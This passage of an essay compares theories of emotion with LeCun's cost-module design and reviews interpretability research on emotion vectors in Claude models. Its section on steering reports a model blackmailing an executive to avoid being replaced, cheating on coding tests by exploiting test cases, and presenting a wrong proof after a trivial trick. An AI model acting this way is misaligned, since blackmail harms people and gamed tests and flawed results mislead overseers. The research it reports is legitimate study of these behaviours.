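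*Perceptual* theories avoid the problem with mice, because an animal can perceive something without having a concept of it. On this view, fear is an experience of danger, much as seeing is an experience of colour. Critics reply that emotions need prior information, since a hiker has to see the bear, or believe it is there, before she can fear it. They also point out that people have reasons for their emotions but don't need a reason to see red. Tappolet describes a newer proposal of her own, which models emotions on the way minds represent *magnitudes*, a process that depends less directly on the senses.

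LeCun's cost module closely resembles this last proposal. It comes one step after perception, takes in a state and outputs a magnitude. His separate sub-costs could also distinguish danger from contamination, which the total can't do. If emotions are non-conceptual evaluations, a machine with such a module has at least the beginnings of them. But a heat cost of 10 isn't yet an evaluation *of the pan*, although the machine could work out that the pan is the cause. Perceptual theorists also usually think of emotions as experiences, and a number need not be an experience.

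LeCun's reason for his conclusion is that the cost drives behaviour. An evaluative theory can support the conclusion, but not that reason. A judgmental theorist wouldn't need the cost to drive behaviour, since the insurance clerk's judgement about last month's fire doesn't drive any behaviour.

### Rewards and punishers

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has a theory that suits LeCun better. Rolls (2018), in *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce and that have certain functions. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape from or avoid. Much of the variety of emotions comes from what happens to the reward or punisher:

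| Event | Emotions, from weaker to stronger |
|---|---|
| A reward arrives | Pleasure, elation, ecstasy |
| A punisher arrives, or something signals one | Apprehension, fear, terror |
| An expected reward fails to arrive, or a reward ends | Frustration, anger, rage; or sadness, grief |
| An expected punisher fails to arrive, or a punisher ends | Relief |

In the third row, the animal may become angry if it can respond actively and sad if it can't. The scheme includes quiet sadness and relief, even though they don't interrupt anything.

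The parts of Rolls's theory match LeCun's design almost one for one. Genes specify the basic rewards and punishers, as a designer specifies the intrinsic cost. The animal learns which other things predict them, as the critic does. The animal can then take any action that gains the reward or avoids the punisher, which is the actor's role. Rolls excludes habits from his definition of emotion because an animal can perform them almost automatically and with little emotion. LeCun's machine would therefore have emotions in Mode-2 but few or none in Mode-1.

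The fit is weaker in the last two rows, where the emotion depends on comparing what happened with what the agent expected. Suppose the critic predicts a heat cost of 10 and the actual cost is 0. A person might feel relief, but LeCun's machine only uses the difference of 10 to adjust the critic for next time.

Rolls also gives emotion nine functions. One is motivating action, which LeCun's cost does whenever the machine plans. Another is that an emotion can last for minutes or longer after the event, which helps keep behaviour directed at a goal. This persistence is close to control precedence, and nothing in the cost module provides it. Rolls's account therefore supports LeCun's inference if working to obtain rewards and avoid punishers is enough for emotion, but not if emotion also requires the other functions.

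The same definition may be too generous. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) describes a cool-headed chess player who tracks how well the game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. Williams also observes that people often become anxious as they get closer to what they want. A runner who is leading in the last hundred metres may be more nervous than at the start, although her chances of winning have never been better. Rolls could plausibly answer that she now has more to lose, but this explanation requires an agent to represent the possible loss separately, because a single cost averaged over winning and losing would keep falling as her chances improved.

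### If emotions are feelings

For William James, the man's fear of the fire is his feeling of the changes in his own body. Feeling theories are attractive because many people use the word "emotion" to mean how an emotion feels. They also explain simply why an operating system isn't afraid, and under them nostalgia can be an emotion whatever the woman is doing with her hands.

According to Tappolet, the main objection to treating emotions as feelings of bodily changes is that such feelings are either about nothing or about those changes, and neither seems right for an emotion. A hiker fears the bear, not her heartbeat. Later followers of James have responded by combining bodily feelings with evaluations or with readiness to act.

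None of this would support LeCun's inference. If an emotion has to be felt, a module that outputs a number doesn't show that a machine has emotions unless someone also shows that the machine feels something. Even if we set consciousness aside, James would look instead for sensors that register changes in the robot's own body, such as tensed motors, and those changes would have to come before the emotion. James counted the impulse to run among these changes, so his theory needs some of the reconfiguration that control theorists describe, to give the person something to feel.

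### Pain and hunger

Pain is a harder case for control theories than a fire alarm because it concerns the person's own body, takes over attention and keeps coming back. Williams cites experiments in which intense pain made people worse at tasks as simple as telling high tones from low ones. If interruption on behalf of one's own needs were enough for emotion, pain would be an emotion. Most people don't class it as one, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird deny that either pain or hunger is an emotion. Their theory ties emotions to turning points in plans, but hunger can build steadily while a plan is going well.

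Sloman's example of a pin-prick, which can hurt without troubling anyone, suggests a distinction between pain and emotion. A patient may feel the needle and keep chatting to the nurse. If he also dreads the next injection, the dread is a further state about the pain. Rolls makes a similar distinction by listing pain among the unlearned reinforcers, which can *produce* emotions.

LeCun ignores this boundary when he uses the term "instantaneous emotions", but his grouping isn't arbitrary. Pain, hunger, fear and joy are all pleasant or unpleasant, so "affect" would be a better word for the group. Even then, an intrinsic cost does only part of what pain does. A person with a headache may take a painkiller, which reduces the pain without treating its cause. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent a machine from doing the equivalent.

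### Emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers can test this differently in large language models, because they can change a state inside the model and see what it does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, showing a character with that emotion but never naming it. They averaged the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text, over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each emotion, a direction in the activations that goes with, say, desperation.

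The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The main dimension along which the vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models from other developers.

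Sofroniew and colleagues then *steered* the model by adding or subtracting a vector while the model worked. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, the model had to write code to sum a list faster than any honest solution could, but it could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases.

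| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" or towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

These effects are large, and a simple rating of good or bad doesn't explain them, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues call such states "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything.

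### Bias or control?

It is less clear whether these states do what control theorists require. There are some signs that they accompany the detection of possible problems outside the current task. When a user asked for help sorting data in increasingly nonsensical terms, the "afraid" vector became active as the model's reasoning turned to the possibility that the user was unwell.

There are also hints of interruption. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from "calm", it kept breaking off its reasoning with "WAIT". Williams describes a similar result by Han and colleagues, who trained a small model to navigate a maze and identified a direction in its activations that tracked failure. Strengthening that direction made the model repeatedly doubt and restart its reasoning, which is interruption without a new priority.

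An experiment by Ren and colleagues, also in Williams's review, gave models a more useful kind of interruption, a command for ending a conversation. The models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation that they said made them less happy, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams suggests another explanation, that the models had learned which topics were inappropriate and that this affected both what they reported and when they left. Nobody had yet steered the relevant internal state to see whether it would make a model leave.

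Goldenberg and Gross deny that Claude's emotion vectors reorganise anything. In their view, the vectors shape the output as any other context would, without narrowing attention, speeding up decisions or changing motivation. One of their reasons is that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. This reason seems inadequate, because how much attention a language model gives to each earlier word depends on its activations, so a vector could in principle redirect attention without changing that structure. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that a small Llama model, while writing a reply, gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per word fragment as other words. This shows that emotional material gets priority, but not that an emotion vector causes the model to attend differently to everything else, as fear causes people to do.

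The evidence on motivation is better. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity by how often the model chose it. The most and least popular examples they mention were about 1,900 points apart. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. But a cost module can also change what an agent prefers, by rating one option better than another.

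The vectors look least like human emotions when it comes to holding a priority. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The classifier did far better than chance on similar dialogues, but they didn't trust it because in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content.

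A language model may not need a lasting state, because it can look back at its earlier activations whenever they become relevant. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that this lets a model maintain an emotional trajectory across a conversation. That could give an emotion continuing influence, but control precedence also requires the old concern to interrupt when the conversation has moved on.

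The steering experiments can't settle this, because the researchers held the state in place by applying the vector throughout each test. The results don't show whether the model would have maintained the state on its own.

Anthropic's follow-up on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, tracked how the vectors rose and fell when no steering was applied. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses one case, in which the model attempted an impossible proof. The "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. The vector spiked again when the model doubted the trick, then gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as the model presented a final proof, which was wrong.

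Peiris suggests that the vectors may track situations, such as having no options left, and line up with emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional language. On this reading, the desperation vector became less active because the model had found a path, and no emotion drove the cheating. She thinks satisfaction with a wrong proof is odd if the vectors are emotions, but people are often pleased with wrong answers they believe are right. Oatley and Johnson-Laird also define the triggers of emotions as situations, specifically turning points in a plan, so they could accept much of her description. They would still want to know whether the desperation then took control.

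Researchers could test that directly by letting a model fail at a coding task until its "desperate" vector rose without steering, then having the user change the subject to holiday plans. If the model kept returning to the failed code, even after an instruction to drop it, it would have something like control precedence. If the vector's activation fell and the model planned the holiday without returning to the code, its desperation would have only biased its work on the current task.
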